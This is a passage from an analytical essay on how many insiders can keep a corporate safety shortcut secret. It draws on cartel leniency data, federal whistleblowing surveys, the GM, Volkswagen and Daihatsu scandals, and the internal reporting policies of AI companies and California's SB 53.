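Cartels provide the largest set of data on secret business groups. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) covers 524 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. The average cartel had five members and lasted just over six years. It matches the best size of 5 in the model above only by coincidence, because the members were companies, and each could have had many insiders. The figures also don't show how large a cartel can be without anyone finding it, because they include only cartels that were prosecuted. The number of members is missing for many cases that involved trade associations, some of which had large memberships.

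Many governments try to break up cartels by reducing or cancelling the punishment of a member that confesses early. Suppose that a member who confesses today escapes punishment but gives up future profits worth 1, while a member who waits pays a penalty of 10 if someone else confesses first. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance that someone else confesses is below 10 per cent. If each of the others has a 5 per cent chance of confessing, the chance that at least one does is just under 10 per cent in a group of three but 14 per cent in a group of four, so everyone in the larger group would do better to confess at once.

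This reverses the volunteer's dilemma, because an insider who expects someone else to report now has a reason to report sooner. Larger groups are less able to keep the secret because each member has to worry about more people reporting first.

The evidence that leniency works this well is mixed. Levenstein and Suslow found that the stronger US programme had no significant effect on the rate at which cartels broke up, although their results suggested that somewhat fewer formed. If leniency prevented the most fragile cartels from forming, the cartels left in the data would be sturdier, which could hide an effect on break-ups. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, analysed 20 years of US cases and found that discoveries rose after the programme began and then declined, like the disclosures in the example of the 100 companies. This pattern is consistent with both better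 detection and stronger deterrence. Brenner (2009) studied the European Commission's 1996 programme and found no clear evidence that it made collusion harder.

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of missing cartels because researchers can also observe undetected ones. Experiments such as Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008) generally find that leniency reduces the number of cartels that form. In some, however, the cartels that still form charge higher prices.

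The race to confess also seems to need an investigation to start it. Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall estimated in 2015 that 80 to 90 per cent of US leniency applications came after the Department of Justice had opened one. Leniency may therefore do more to help investigators prove what they already suspect than to reveal secrets nobody was looking for.

Applications for leniency fell by 58 per cent across member countries between 2015 and 2021, according to the OECD's *The future of leniency programmes* (2023). Fewer companies may be forming cartels, or fewer may think that confessing is worthwhile, but we can't tell which from the number of applications alone.

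A leniency programme for safety shortcuts would mainly affect people who could be punished. The executive who cancelled a test and the author who signed the false report might race to confess, but an engineer who only noticed that the test was missing has no penalty to escape. Whistleblower rewards could give her a similar reason to report quickly.

### From cartels to company staff

Members of a criminal group know what they are joining, and the group can choose people it expects to stay silent. A laboratory hires engineers for their skill, and many of them may care about safety, so p should be higher there. But the defendants in the electrical-equipment case were not career criminals. Geis recounts in *White Collar Crime* that they included several vice-presidents of General Electric and Westinghouse, and that a reporter described them as typical businessmen. Price-fixing meetings were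 "a way of life" in the industry, according to Reason's *The Great Electrical Equipment Conspiracy*, and in 1961 a judge jailed seven executives and gave 23 others suspended sentences. Ordinary staff can evidently take part in a secret for years if it seems a normal part of the job.

A cartel's members also share its profits, whereas most insiders at a laboratory gain little from a skipped test. The executive who cancels the test may get most of the benefit, while the engineers who notice are left to worry and perhaps take some of the blame. The executive also cannot fully control how many people find out, because staff learn about the test through their normal work. There may therefore be many more insiders than the executive would have chosen.

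Employees who resign take their knowledge with them. Suppose a crew of 5 replaces one member at the end of each year. After five years, 10 people know about the shortcut, although only 5 of them still work on it. That makes 35 insider-years instead of 25, which raises the chance of a disclosure over the period from 22 to 30 per cent at p = 1 per cent. Former staff may also have less reason to protect the company. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high, presumably because members then cared less about future profits. An engineer who has left the laboratory may have no future there to protect, though she may still own shares in it.

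A company's routine records, such as test schedules, access logs and messages, can show that nobody ran a test, and an investigator can ask for them after a single tip. An insider who has such records may not need a second witness. If one report is enough instead of two, the best group size in the model falls from about 25 people to 5.

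## Organisational culture: how many people can know and stay silent

How many people can safely share a secret depends on the individual disclosure rate, p. This rate depends partly on personal circumstances, such as whether an engineer has savings or another job offer. It also depends on the culture colleagues share, meaning their habits and expectations about what counts as wrong and what happens to people who object. A change in culture can therefore change everyone's p at once. If p falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, 300 insiders are no more likely to disclose the missing test than 3 were before. Differences in culture are also one reason some companies might stay silent however many people know, as in the earlier example of insiders who are not independent.

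### When exceptions become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of how people stop noticing that a safety standard has lapsed. In January 1986 the US space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard, because rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed. Engineers at NASA and at the rocket's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had known for years that hot gas was damaging the seals, which the design did not allow for. Each time a shuttle returned safely, they accepted the damage as a tolerable risk and judged the next flight against the last one instead of the original design.

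In her 1996 book on the launch, Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that most of the people involved had followed the agreed procedures and believed they were acting properly, whereas a common explanation of the disaster was that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers did argue that the weather was too cold for the seals, but their managers overruled them, and the objection never reached the officials who made the final decision.

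The missing test could become normal in the same way. The laboratory skips it once to meet a deadline, and nothing bad happens. It skips the test again for the next two releases, and by the fourth, staff describe the test as optional. All 300 may know that nobody ran it, but few think they have anything to report. Legal protection and rewards would do little to raise p, because these people are not afraid. Someone who joined after the third release and read the public promise might be more likely to object than colleagues who had watched the standard decline.

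### When speaking seems useless or dangerous

People who see that something is wrong may still keep quiet. In 2000, the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken described "organisational silence", in which staff share the beliefs that raising problems is dangerous and not worth the effort. Morrison and Milliken traced these beliefs partly to managers who dislike criticism and assume that they know best. Staff tell each other what happened to people who spoke up, so even someone who has never reported anything can come to believe the same.

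The US Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that hears civil servants' complaints of unfair treatment, has for decades asked federal employees whether they report misconduct they know about. According to the congressional auditor GAO, the board's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) found that 69 per cent of employees who knew of misconduct in 1983 did not report it. The main reason, which 53 per cent gave, was that they thought nothing would be done.

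The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) compares two later surveys. The last five rows of the table cover only respondents who had seen illegal or wasteful activity, and these respondents could choose more than one answer.

| | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| People who responded | 13,432 | about 42,000 |
| Saw illegal or wasteful activity in the past year | 17.7% | 11.1% |
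| Did not report it | 39.8% | 35.0% |
| Told their immediate supervisor | 35.9% | 33.4% |
| Told their agency's inspector general | 5.6% | 5.1% |
| Told Congress | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Told the news media | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Some of those who spoke told only people who had no power to act. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) sorted the 2010 answers by whom each person had told. About 36 per cent of observers told nobody, 16 per cent told only friends, family, colleagues or someone unspecified, and 48 per cent told somebody with the power to act. About 10 per cent went to someone outside their agency's chain, such as a union representative, the police or a member of Congress.

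These figures come closer to a measurement of p than Grimes's do, because they are based on people who say they saw the wrongdoing instead of everyone on the staff list. p appears to depend enormously on who hears the disclosure, since it was about 48 per cent for telling anyone able to act and 0.6 per cent for telling the press. At the rate for the press, the chance of a press leak within a year would be 17 per cent with 30 independent insiders and 84 per cent with 300.

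Neither figure applies directly to a safety shortcut. Most of the activity that federal employees saw was waste, and only about 5 per cent involved a danger to public health or safety. The surveys also covered only current government employees, so they missed anyone who had reported something and then resigned or lost their job.

In 2010 the board also asked everyone what would affect their decision to report wrongdoing if they saw it the next day. The most common concern was whether they had enough proof (74 per cent), followed by whether the problem was serious enough. More people worried that nothing would be done (54 per cent) than that they would be suspended, demoted or fired (37 per cent). About a third (34 per cent) said that believing someone else had already reported it might influence them, which is the reasoning behind the volunteer's dilemma.

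The board concluded that futility deters people more than fear does, but one of the figures behind this conclusion looks wrong. In the board's chart, 62 per cent of people thought protection from reprisal was important, and 90 per cent thought it was important that the problem be corrected. However, the published answers on protection add up to only 77 per cent, while those on the other questions add up to about 100. If the missing respondents chose "somewhat important", for which the board gives an oddly low 2.5 per cent, the true figure for protection is about 85 per cent, and fear matters nearly as much as futility.

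People who fear reprisal have some reason to. In both 1992 and 2010, about a third of those whose employers identified them as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or threats. The board also asked about reprisals against whistleblowers in general. Whistleblowers Blog reports that the share of employees who perceived them rose from 8.1 per cent in 2010 to 14.3 per cent in 2016. One visible dismissal may lower p for everyone who hears about it, so a company may be able to silence 300 people without threatening each one.

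### Loyalty, the mission and the race

An insider may also stay silent out of concern for other people. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, ran five studies of how people choose between treating everyone fairly and standing by their own group. In one, they scored people on both values and asked how likely they would be to report a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative for crimes from petty theft to murder. They explained in The New York Times that the difference between the two scores predicted people's answers, although neither score did so alone. People who valued fairness more than loyalty were more willing to report. In a further experiment, leading some people to put fairness first increased actual reporting in an online marketplace.

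Managers can influence the balance. A laboratory that constantly describes its staff as a family gives the engineer more reason to think of reporting as betrayal. But loyalty can also encourage reporting. Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers also choose between loyalties, and that reminding people of the larger groups they belong to may make reporting easier. An engineer who thinks of herself as a member of a profession, or as a citizen, can report the missing test out of loyalty to that larger group.

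Belief in a company's mission could make this choice harder to see. Suppose the engineer thinks that her laboratory is more careful than its rivals, and that the public will be worse off if a rival wins. She may then conclude that exposing the missing test would hurt the people the test was meant to protect, so that fairness and loyalty both seem to favour silence. Some AI companies present themselves as the careful competitor, so their staff could easily reason this way. Whether this reasoning keeps people silent is difficult to test, because those who stayed silent for other reasons may offer it afterwards as an excuse.

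### One engineer at General Motors

General Motors (GM) took about a decade to recall cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving. When it slipped, the engine stalled, power steering and power brakes failed, and the airbags would not deploy in a crash. GM recalled 2.6 million cars in 2014 and commissioned an investigation by Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor. His team interviewed more than 230 people and collected over 41 million documents. Insurance Journal's *GM Report Uncovers 11 Years of Mishandling Ignition Switch* (2014) notes that Valukas chaired a law firm that acted for GM, so he was not a complete outsider.

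Valukas (2014) told the US Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* that a single engineer had approved the ignition switch, although it fell far below GM's specification. In 2006 the same engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, which hid the change. He later told GM's safety engineers that he had never changed the switch.

Many other people knew some of the facts. Engineers knew from the start that the cars stalled, but treated this as an inconvenience because they did not understand that a stall disabled the airbags. They took possible fixes to several committees, which debated whether the fixes were worth the cost. Other staff noticed in 2007 that airbags were failing to deploy, but did not connect this to the switch. By 2011 GM staff knew that the switch might be to blame, and the company's outside lawyers had warned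 that it could face punitive damages. The investigation still made little progress until 2013, when an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took two switches apart and found that they differed. GM took another ten months to recall the cars.

According to The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released*, Valukas described staff who were reluctant to report problems to their superiors or put safety concerns in writing. They used the name "GM nod" for meetings in which everyone agreed to a plan and then did nothing. GM dismissed 15 employees for misconduct or failure to act (Fortune, 2014).

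Only a few people, rather than hundreds, may have known enough to disclose the hidden change. If the engineer alone knew, an ordinary p of 1 per cent would give a 93 per cent chance that the secret lasted from 2006 to 2013, even without a culture of silence. Culture probably mattered more in stopping the others from combining what they knew, since people who avoid writing concerns down leave their colleagues few records to work from.

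In its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, the Center for Auto Safety disputes that engineers misunderstood the danger. It points out that stalling had prompted more than 300 safety recalls, and that GM had lost a court case on whether loss of power was a safety defect. If the group is right, many more people knew enough to report a shortcut than Valukas's account implies.

### Objections inside Volkswagen

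The Volkswagen (VW) case fits the idea of a widely shared secret better. As part of its guilty plea in 2017, the company agreed to a statement of facts, which the Justice Department published. In 2006, engineers were designing a diesel engine for the United States, where selling diesel cars was an important goal for the company. Their supervisors realised that the engine could not meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides and still attract enough buyers. The engineers therefore wrote software that recognised the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. On the road, the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the legal limit.

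Several people objected almost immediately. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that a function of this kind must not go into the American cars. That autumn, junior engineers raised objections with their supervisors' support, and the matter went to the head of engine development for the VW brand. In November he decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. When engineers explained the software to two senior supervisors in 2012, each told them to destroy the document they had used. Staff raised concerns again before a supervisor approved an improved version in April 2013.

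All these people had disclosed the shortcut to someone who could stop it, so p was high in that sense. But their reports went to managers who wanted the software. Ten more objections to the same managers would have changed little, and the later objectors may have known that the earlier ones had failed.

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University found that two VW cars emitted far more pollution on the road than in the test. Regulators questioned the company for more than a year and threatened not to approve its 2016 models. VW staff gave them false explanations until August 2015, when one employee disobeyed instructions and told California's regulators that the cars behaved differently during tests. VW formally admitted the truth two weeks later. The insider confirmed the secret only after outsiders had found evidence and asked specific questions.

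The statement of facts describes six supervisors who knew about the software, along with an unspecified number of engineers, some at another company. About 40 employees of VW and its subsidiary Audi deleted documents in 2015, when the admission was imminent, though some of them may have learned of the software late. If 40 people had known throughout the nine years, each with an independent 1 per cent yearly chance of going to outsiders, the chance that none would do so was only 3 per cent. With 10 people, it would have been 40 per cent. The case therefore suggests a low p for outside disclosure only if the larger number is closer to the truth. People also remember the case partly because the secret lasted so long, which makes it a biased guide to p elsewhere.

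### Three decades at Daihatsu

Daihatsu, a Japanese carmaker owned by Toyota, admitted in April 2023 that it had rigged side-collision tests on 88,000 cars. An outside committee then found 174 more irregularities in 25 categories of test, affecting 64 models and three engines, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023). The earliest dated from 1989, and irregularities became more common from 2014, according to Fortune (2023). Daihatsu stopped shipping all its current models.

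The committee's chairman, Makoto Kaiami, blamed pressure to deliver good results. In CarSifu's *Toyota vows reform after affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal*, he compared working conditions to a black box and said that people in charge of sites could not report problems to their superiors. He also criticised senior managers for having little contact with workers. This is close to organisational silence, although frequent irregularities over many years may also have come to seem normal.

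Press reports in 2023 credited an internal whistleblower with the first discovery of irregularities at Daihatsu. The number of people who knew is not public, and multiplying the company's workforce by 34 years would be misleading. The irregularities involved different tests and models, so they may have been many small secrets, each known to a few people for a short time. If an average of ten people had known one continuous secret since 1989, and each had a 1 per cent chance of disclosing it in any year, the chance of an earlier disclosure would have been 97 per cent.

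| | General Motors | Volkswagen | Daihatsu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | About a decade until the recall; about 7 years for the hidden change | About 9 years | Up to 34 years |
| People who knew | One engineer approved the change; many knew parts; total unknown | Six supervisors and an unknown number of engineers | Unknown |
| Internal reports | Engineers took the stalls to committees | Engineers objected in 2006 and again by 2013 | A whistleblower in 2023, according to the press |
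| Who exposed it | An expert for a plaintiff | University researchers, then an employee | An insider, then an outside committee |

### What people say and what they do

Most people surveyed about whistleblowing have never faced the decision, so researchers often ask what they would do. In the 2010 federal survey, 62 per cent said they would be likely to report their supervisor and 68 per cent a colleague. Among those who had actually seen wrongdoing, 48 per cent told someone able to act. The two groups differ, but other evidence also suggests that people overestimate how likely they are to report wrongdoing. Dungan and colleagues cite a staged experiment in which only 9.4 per cent of participants blew the whistle when they had the opportunity.

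Stated intentions are also a misleading guide to what causes reporting. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. Features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to whether people said they would report than to whether they had reported. A company that surveys its staff about a hypothetical shortcut may therefore find strong patterns that largely disappear when a real one occurs.

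In the federal data, Dungan and colleagues found that people who feared reprisal were less likely to say they would report wrongdoing. But among those who had seen wrongdoing, fear of reprisal did not significantly predict who had reported it. Fear could still matter, because people who placed more importance on anonymity and protection were less likely to have reported.

### Whether culture can be measured in advance

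Critics can fairly object that culture explains silence only after the fact. An investigator who arrives after a scandal already knows that people stayed silent and can usually find habits to blame. Nobody interviewed 230 people at a carmaker without a hidden defect to see whether committees and nodding were just as common there. A cultural explanation may also suit the company. Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* reports that GM's chief executive used the findings to say there had been no conspiracy, and the Center for Auto Safety called Valukas's report damage control.

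The objection is weaker if somebody can measure a feature of the workplace before anyone knows who will report. Dungan and colleagues reduced a long list of survey questions to 14 factors and tested which ones distinguished people who had reported wrongdoing from those who had told nobody. Reporting was more common among people who thought their organisation treated staff fairly and who understood what the official watchdogs did. It was less common among people who doubted their proof or the seriousness of the problem. Among personal values, concern for others made reporting more likely and loyalty made it less likely.

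The differences were modest. In this comparison, 57 per cent had reported. A one-point rise in concern for others, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of reporting by 1.32, which would raise that share to about 64 per cent. A one-point rise in loyalty would lower it from 57 to about 54 per cent, and this link became uncertain once the researchers controlled for how frequent and costly the wrongdoing was. These effects are far smaller than the hundredfold fall in p that would make 300 insiders as likely to all stay silent as 3.

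The survey also measured everything at the same time. Someone who reported wrongdoing and saw the agency fix it may have rated the agency as fairer afterwards. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* says the results were similar when the researchers repeated the study with 150 people from many professions, who were told only that it was a workplace survey. This makes it less likely that people exaggerated their values because they knew the study was about ethics, but it cannot show whether they held their views before they reported wrongdoing. Participants expected organisational factors to matter much more than they did.

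These studies could still underestimate the effect of culture, because they compare individuals. If everyone at a company believes that reporting is useless, that belief cannot explain why one employee there reports and another does not. Its effect would appear only in a study that compared many companies. The VW engineers' experience suggests that such a study should also record what managers did with each report.

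A regulator could collect the evidence by asking staff at many laboratories the questions that the Merit Systems Protection Board uses. When the Board asked federal employees in 2010, 63 per cent said their agency encouraged them to report wrongdoing, but only 42 per cent thought they could do so without making their lives harder, and 22 per cent expected praise. The regulator could then inspect the laboratories at random, find shortcuts that had not yet been discovered, and check whether insiders had reported them more often at laboratories where staff had given more favourable answers.

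## Internal reporting channels

The Volkswagen engineers who objected to the emissions software took their objections to managers who wanted it. Many companies let staff report to a compliance office or an anonymous hotline instead. Insiders may be much more willing to use these channels than to go to a regulator. But the company runs most of them, so a report may lead it to end a shortcut or may only warn the people hiding it.

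### Who hears the report

If the engineer who noticed the missing test reports it within the laboratory, her choice of whom to tell affects what management learns and how easily it can stop her report from going further.

| Channel | What management learns | What management can block |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Who objects and what she knows | The whole report, if the manager ordered the shortcut or fears the person who did |
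| Compliance office | The allegation and usually her name, though the office may keep her name from her manager | The investigation, because the office usually answers to executives |
| Anonymous hotline | The allegation and any details that hint at who wrote it | The investigation, as with the compliance office |
| Board member | The allegation, once the board member asks executives about it | The records the board member needs to check it |
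| Outside ombudsman | Only what she allows the ombudsman to pass on | The remedy, because an ombudsman usually can't order one |

An ombudsman is an independent person who hears complaints in confidence and tries to get them resolved. A hotline run by an outside firm is less independent, because the firm takes down the report but a department of the company, such as its lawyers or internal auditors, usually decides what to do about it. Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, found that more than 90 per cent of the large US companies he studied outsourced their hotlines.

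An internal office can also learn more than any one of the insiders who report concerns to it. If each of 30 insiders has a 5 per cent chance of reporting internally within a year, there is a 45 per cent chance that at least two will. The office then has the corroboration that might convince outsiders, while each insider who reported may think she is alone. The escrows that Ayres and Unkovic proposed would send matching complaints to the authorities, but a company's own office can withhold them.

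### How a channel changes the chance of disclosure

If each of 30 insiders has a 5 per cent chance of reporting internally within a year, the chance that at least one does is 79 per cent. If each has a 1 per cent chance of going to outsiders, the chance of an external disclosure is 26 per cent. These rates are illustrative, but a fivefold gap between them is plausible. In a 2010 survey of US federal employees, 48 per cent of those who saw wrongdoing told someone able to act, and about 10 per cent went outside their agency's chain.

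If the laboratory responds to the first report by running the test, it deals with the danger. But the public may never learn that the laboratory released the model untested, and part of the shortcut stays secret until someone corrects the original claim.

If the laboratory ignores internal reports, the chance of external disclosure depends on how many of the staff who made them then report externally. The figures below assume that staff always report internally first, at a rate of 5 per cent a year, and that the laboratory does nothing.

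| Chance within a year | 3 insiders | 30 insiders | 300 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one internal report | 14% | 79% | Over 99.9% |
| External disclosure, if 1 in 20 reporters goes outside | 0.7% | 7% | 53% |
| External disclosure, if 1 in 5 goes outside | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| External disclosure, if 1 in 2 goes outside | 7% | 53% | Over 99.9% |

If one in five of the insiders who report internally then goes outside the company, the chance of disclosure is the same as with no channel and a p of 1 per cent. A channel that leads to no action therefore makes disclosure less likely if fewer than one in five go outside, and more likely if more do. A company that invites reports and then ignores them may create more external whistleblowers than one with no channel.

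A confidential channel can also leave insiders waiting for each other to report, as in the volunteer's dilemma. At these rates, an insider who has not reported could reasonably estimate a 77 per cent chance that at least one of her 29 colleagues already has.

### Do channels correct problems early?

Companies that sell or run hotlines often claim that hotlines catch problems while they are still small. Figures from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which Soltes cites, seem to support this. The typical fraud discovered through a tip had lasted 17 months, compared with 24 months for those found by external auditors and 36 for those found by law enforcement. But colleagues may report easily visible frauds sooner whatever channel the company provides. The employer was also the victim of these frauds, so it had a strong reason to act.

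Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, US law has required listed companies to provide an anonymous way to report accounting concerns. The D&O Diary's *An Important and Enduring SOX Legacy* (2025) relays newspaper reports of hotlines uncovering accounting misreporting. Researchers can't tell from individual successes how often hotlines work, so they have studied large numbers of companies.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies, using data from NAVEX, the largest provider of such systems. About 55 per cent of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 8 per cent workplace safety and 0.7 per cent accounting. If AI laboratories receive a similar mix, the person who opens a report about a missing test may spend most of the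 week on personnel complaints.

Companies with more internal reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), which summarises an earlier draft by Stubben and Welch, compares companies whose use of their internal reporting system differed by one standard deviation, a measure of typical spread. Over the next three years, the more active company had 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4 per cent less in settlements.

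This is good evidence against the idea that many reports mean a company is unusually corrupt, but weaker evidence that hotlines prevent harm. Companies with poor governance used their systems less, so good management may explain why companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits, even though the researchers controlled for other differences between companies. Fewer lawsuits could also mean that fewer victims found out. Stubben and Welch note that internal reports help management resolve a problem before it gets worse or before it can "become known outside the firm". When the problem is a safety shortcut, the public also benefits from an early fix, but may be worse off if it never learns what happened.

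Soltes tested internal reporting channels directly by sending four anonymous inquiries, through company websites or by email, to nearly all of a random sample of 250 large listed US companies. The inquiries described possible accounting manipulation, bribery, harassment and discrimination, and asked what the writer should do. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020), the published version of the study, reports that 20 per cent of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or a link to the wrong page. About 10 per cent did not reply in time, which the earlier version defined as within two weeks. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) reports that one person who answered a hotline did not know it was a hotline.

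About 90 per cent of the companies answered, a better result than critics of hotlines might have expected. But Soltes deliberately chose large companies, which are more likely to have compliance departments. He also measured replies, because outsiders can rarely see whether a company has fixed a problem. He gives the example of ADT, a security company whose hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year. Its forensic audit manager said that before 2014 nobody investigated them adequately. More than seven calls over two years had pointed to one theft scheme, which cost the company more than $100,000. A proper investigation of the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. At the bank Wells Fargo, officers took no action after many hotline reports that staff were creating fake customer accounts.

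A broken channel fails for every insider at once. If one company in five had a channel that blocked all reports, the average chance of a report getting through could not exceed 80 per cent, even with 300 insiders. Regulators could find broken channels by testing them, as Soltes did. Soltes suggests that the FBI should try a company's hotline before prosecutors give the company credit for having one.

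### Do channels keep problems from outsiders?

Some advocates for whistleblowers suspect that internal channels mainly help companies contain bad news. If so, companies with busy hotlines should have fewer external whistleblowers. In their 2018 summary, Stubben and Welch found no sign that busy hotlines led to more reports to regulators, and described this as no association. But in NAVEX's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*, Welch wrote that companies with more hotline reports had fewer external ones. Even if that is right, it could be because the companies fixed the problems or because they persuaded people to drop them.

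People who do go outside have usually tried the company first. The best figures come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets and pays rewards for useful tips:

- Soltes cites an SEC report from 2018 for a figure of 83 per cent among people who reported to the SEC.
- Seven of the eight people who received awards in the 2019 financial year had told their company, according to the SEC's *2019 Annual Report Whistleblower Program* (2019).
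- The figure for successful SEC cases in 2021 was 75 per cent, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a non-profit organisation that supports insiders at AI companies.

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also tried to act internally before going public. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July 2026, he recounts trying from inside to stop Google from signing an AI contract with the Pentagon, then leaving. His dispute was over a policy decision, not a hidden shortcut.

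These figures suggest that most external whistleblowers are not looking for an excuse to harm their employer, but they don't show that internal reporters often go outside. Suppose 100 people report internally, 10 of them later go to a regulator, and 2 other people go to the regulator directly. Then 83 per cent of the external whistleblowers reported internally first, although 90 per cent of the internal reporters never went outside. If 40 later went to the regulator and 8 others went directly, the figure would still be 83 per cent. The dividing line in the earlier example was one in five, so a channel that led to no action would protect the secret in the first case and endanger it in the second.

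The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips, about 12,000 of them from two people, but doesn't give the share of whistleblowers who had reported internally. The SEC doesn't require whistleblowers to go to their company first, though it may pay them more if they do. According to the fraud examiners' 2026 figures, whistleblowers who don't use a hotline most often start with their direct supervisor, who can easily block a report.

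Reporting internally may also carry a higher risk of retaliation than going straight to the SEC. AIWI says that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented involved people who had first reported internally. Most whistleblowers report internally first, so internal reporters would make up most of the cases even if the risk were equal. If 75 per cent of all whistleblowers report internally first, their risk is about six times as high as that of people who go straight to the SEC, and if 83 per cent do, it is about four times as high. Both estimates are rough, because the percentages describe different groups of people. Some difference is to be expected, since a company can't easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

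### What AI companies offer their staff

OpenAI introduced an anonymous reporting service, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, according to its announcement. That October, it became the first leading AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, after criticism of its non-disparagement agreements. Under a longer version issued on 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), staff and contractors can report misconduct to a manager, the legal department, human resources, the security team or the Compliance team, which also runs the Integrity Line.

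The policy separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns", and a missing test could count as either. An intentional violation of a company rule on testing is misconduct. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days. It then gathers documents, interviews people and normally updates the reporter within 30 days. But OpenAI also lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework, which contains its main safety commitments, as an example of a safety concern. The Compliance team consults experts about safety concerns and may take them to senior leaders or a board committee. This process aims to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI says it is not a formal investigation.

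This distinction could matter a great deal to the engineer, because if the executive who cancelled the test had the authority to do so and knew the risks, a review of her safety concern could end without anyone running the test or correcting the public claim. Misconduct investigators would have to ask whether the executive broke the company's rules. Skipping a test that the company promised to run is not a disagreement between experts, though OpenAI can reasonably reply that many safety concerns are, and that an investigation would be the wrong way to handle those.

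OpenAI says it has no access to the technical data that could identify someone who uses the Integrity Line, and that it can exchange messages with an anonymous reporter. Outsiders can't confirm this from the policy alone, and even if it is true, anonymity helps very little when only three people know about the missing test. OpenAI also treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct, so the team that receives an engineer's safety concern may also investigate leaks. However, it says staff may report to outside authorities at any time without telling the company first.

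Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected failures to comply with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company promises as its models become more capable. According to AIWI, other wrongdoing comes under policies that Anthropic had not published. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, and the reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan. Reports about the officer go to Anthropic's president.

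The officer who receives these reports should understand at once why a missing test matters, but he may have taken part in the decision to skip it. An engineer who knows that he did can use the alternative route, but one who knows only that nobody ran the test may send her report to the person who cancelled it. For less sensitive problems, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists an emergency response system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for raising concerns.

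Much less is public about the other companies' policies. In July 2025, xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies on safety, that it had a policy but kept it private because it applied only to xAI employees. This reason is weak, since the public also relies on those employees to report dangers. Google DeepMind and Meta, like xAI, had not published their policies by late January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). A company that keeps its policy private may still have a good channel, but outsiders, including people deciding whether to work there, can't tell.

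### What California requires

SB 53 makes an internal channel a legal duty for the largest developers, in addition to forbidding retaliation against the safety staff it covers. Those staff must have a way to report anonymously to the company. AIWI lists four further duties:

- The developer must send the reporter monthly updates during an investigation.
- It must inform its officers and directors about the reports every quarter.
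- It must notify staff of their rights every year, or display the notice at all times.
- It must have a separate process for reports that accuse senior leaders.

The monthly updates could shorten the time an engineer spends waiting for a company that does not intend to act. If she receives two updates that mention no progress, she has a reason to go to the state. If three people know about the missing test and one of them uses the channel, the quarterly reports could also add the directors to the group of insiders within about three months. The directors can order the test, and they would find it harder to claim later that they knew nothing.

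The duty does not stop people outside the company from learning the secret, but it does not require anyone to tell them either, because all four duties concern the developer's own staff and leaders. Like the act's special protections, it covers only safety staff, so an engineer on another team who notices the gap may have no right to use the channel. OpenAI's policy has no such restriction, but AIWI found no explicit commitment in it to any of the four duties. OpenAI may carry them out anyway, though staff who read only the policy would not know to expect them.

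### The campaign for published policies

AIWI began a campaign on 30 July 2025 to persuade AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. At the time, OpenAI was the only leading AI company that had done so, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025). *Call on AI Companies*, an announcement of the campaign, calls publishing the policy "Level 1" transparency. At Level 2, a company would also publish evidence of how well its system works, such as how many reports it receives, how many are anonymous and how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation. More than 35 organisations and individuals signed, including former employees of AI companies.

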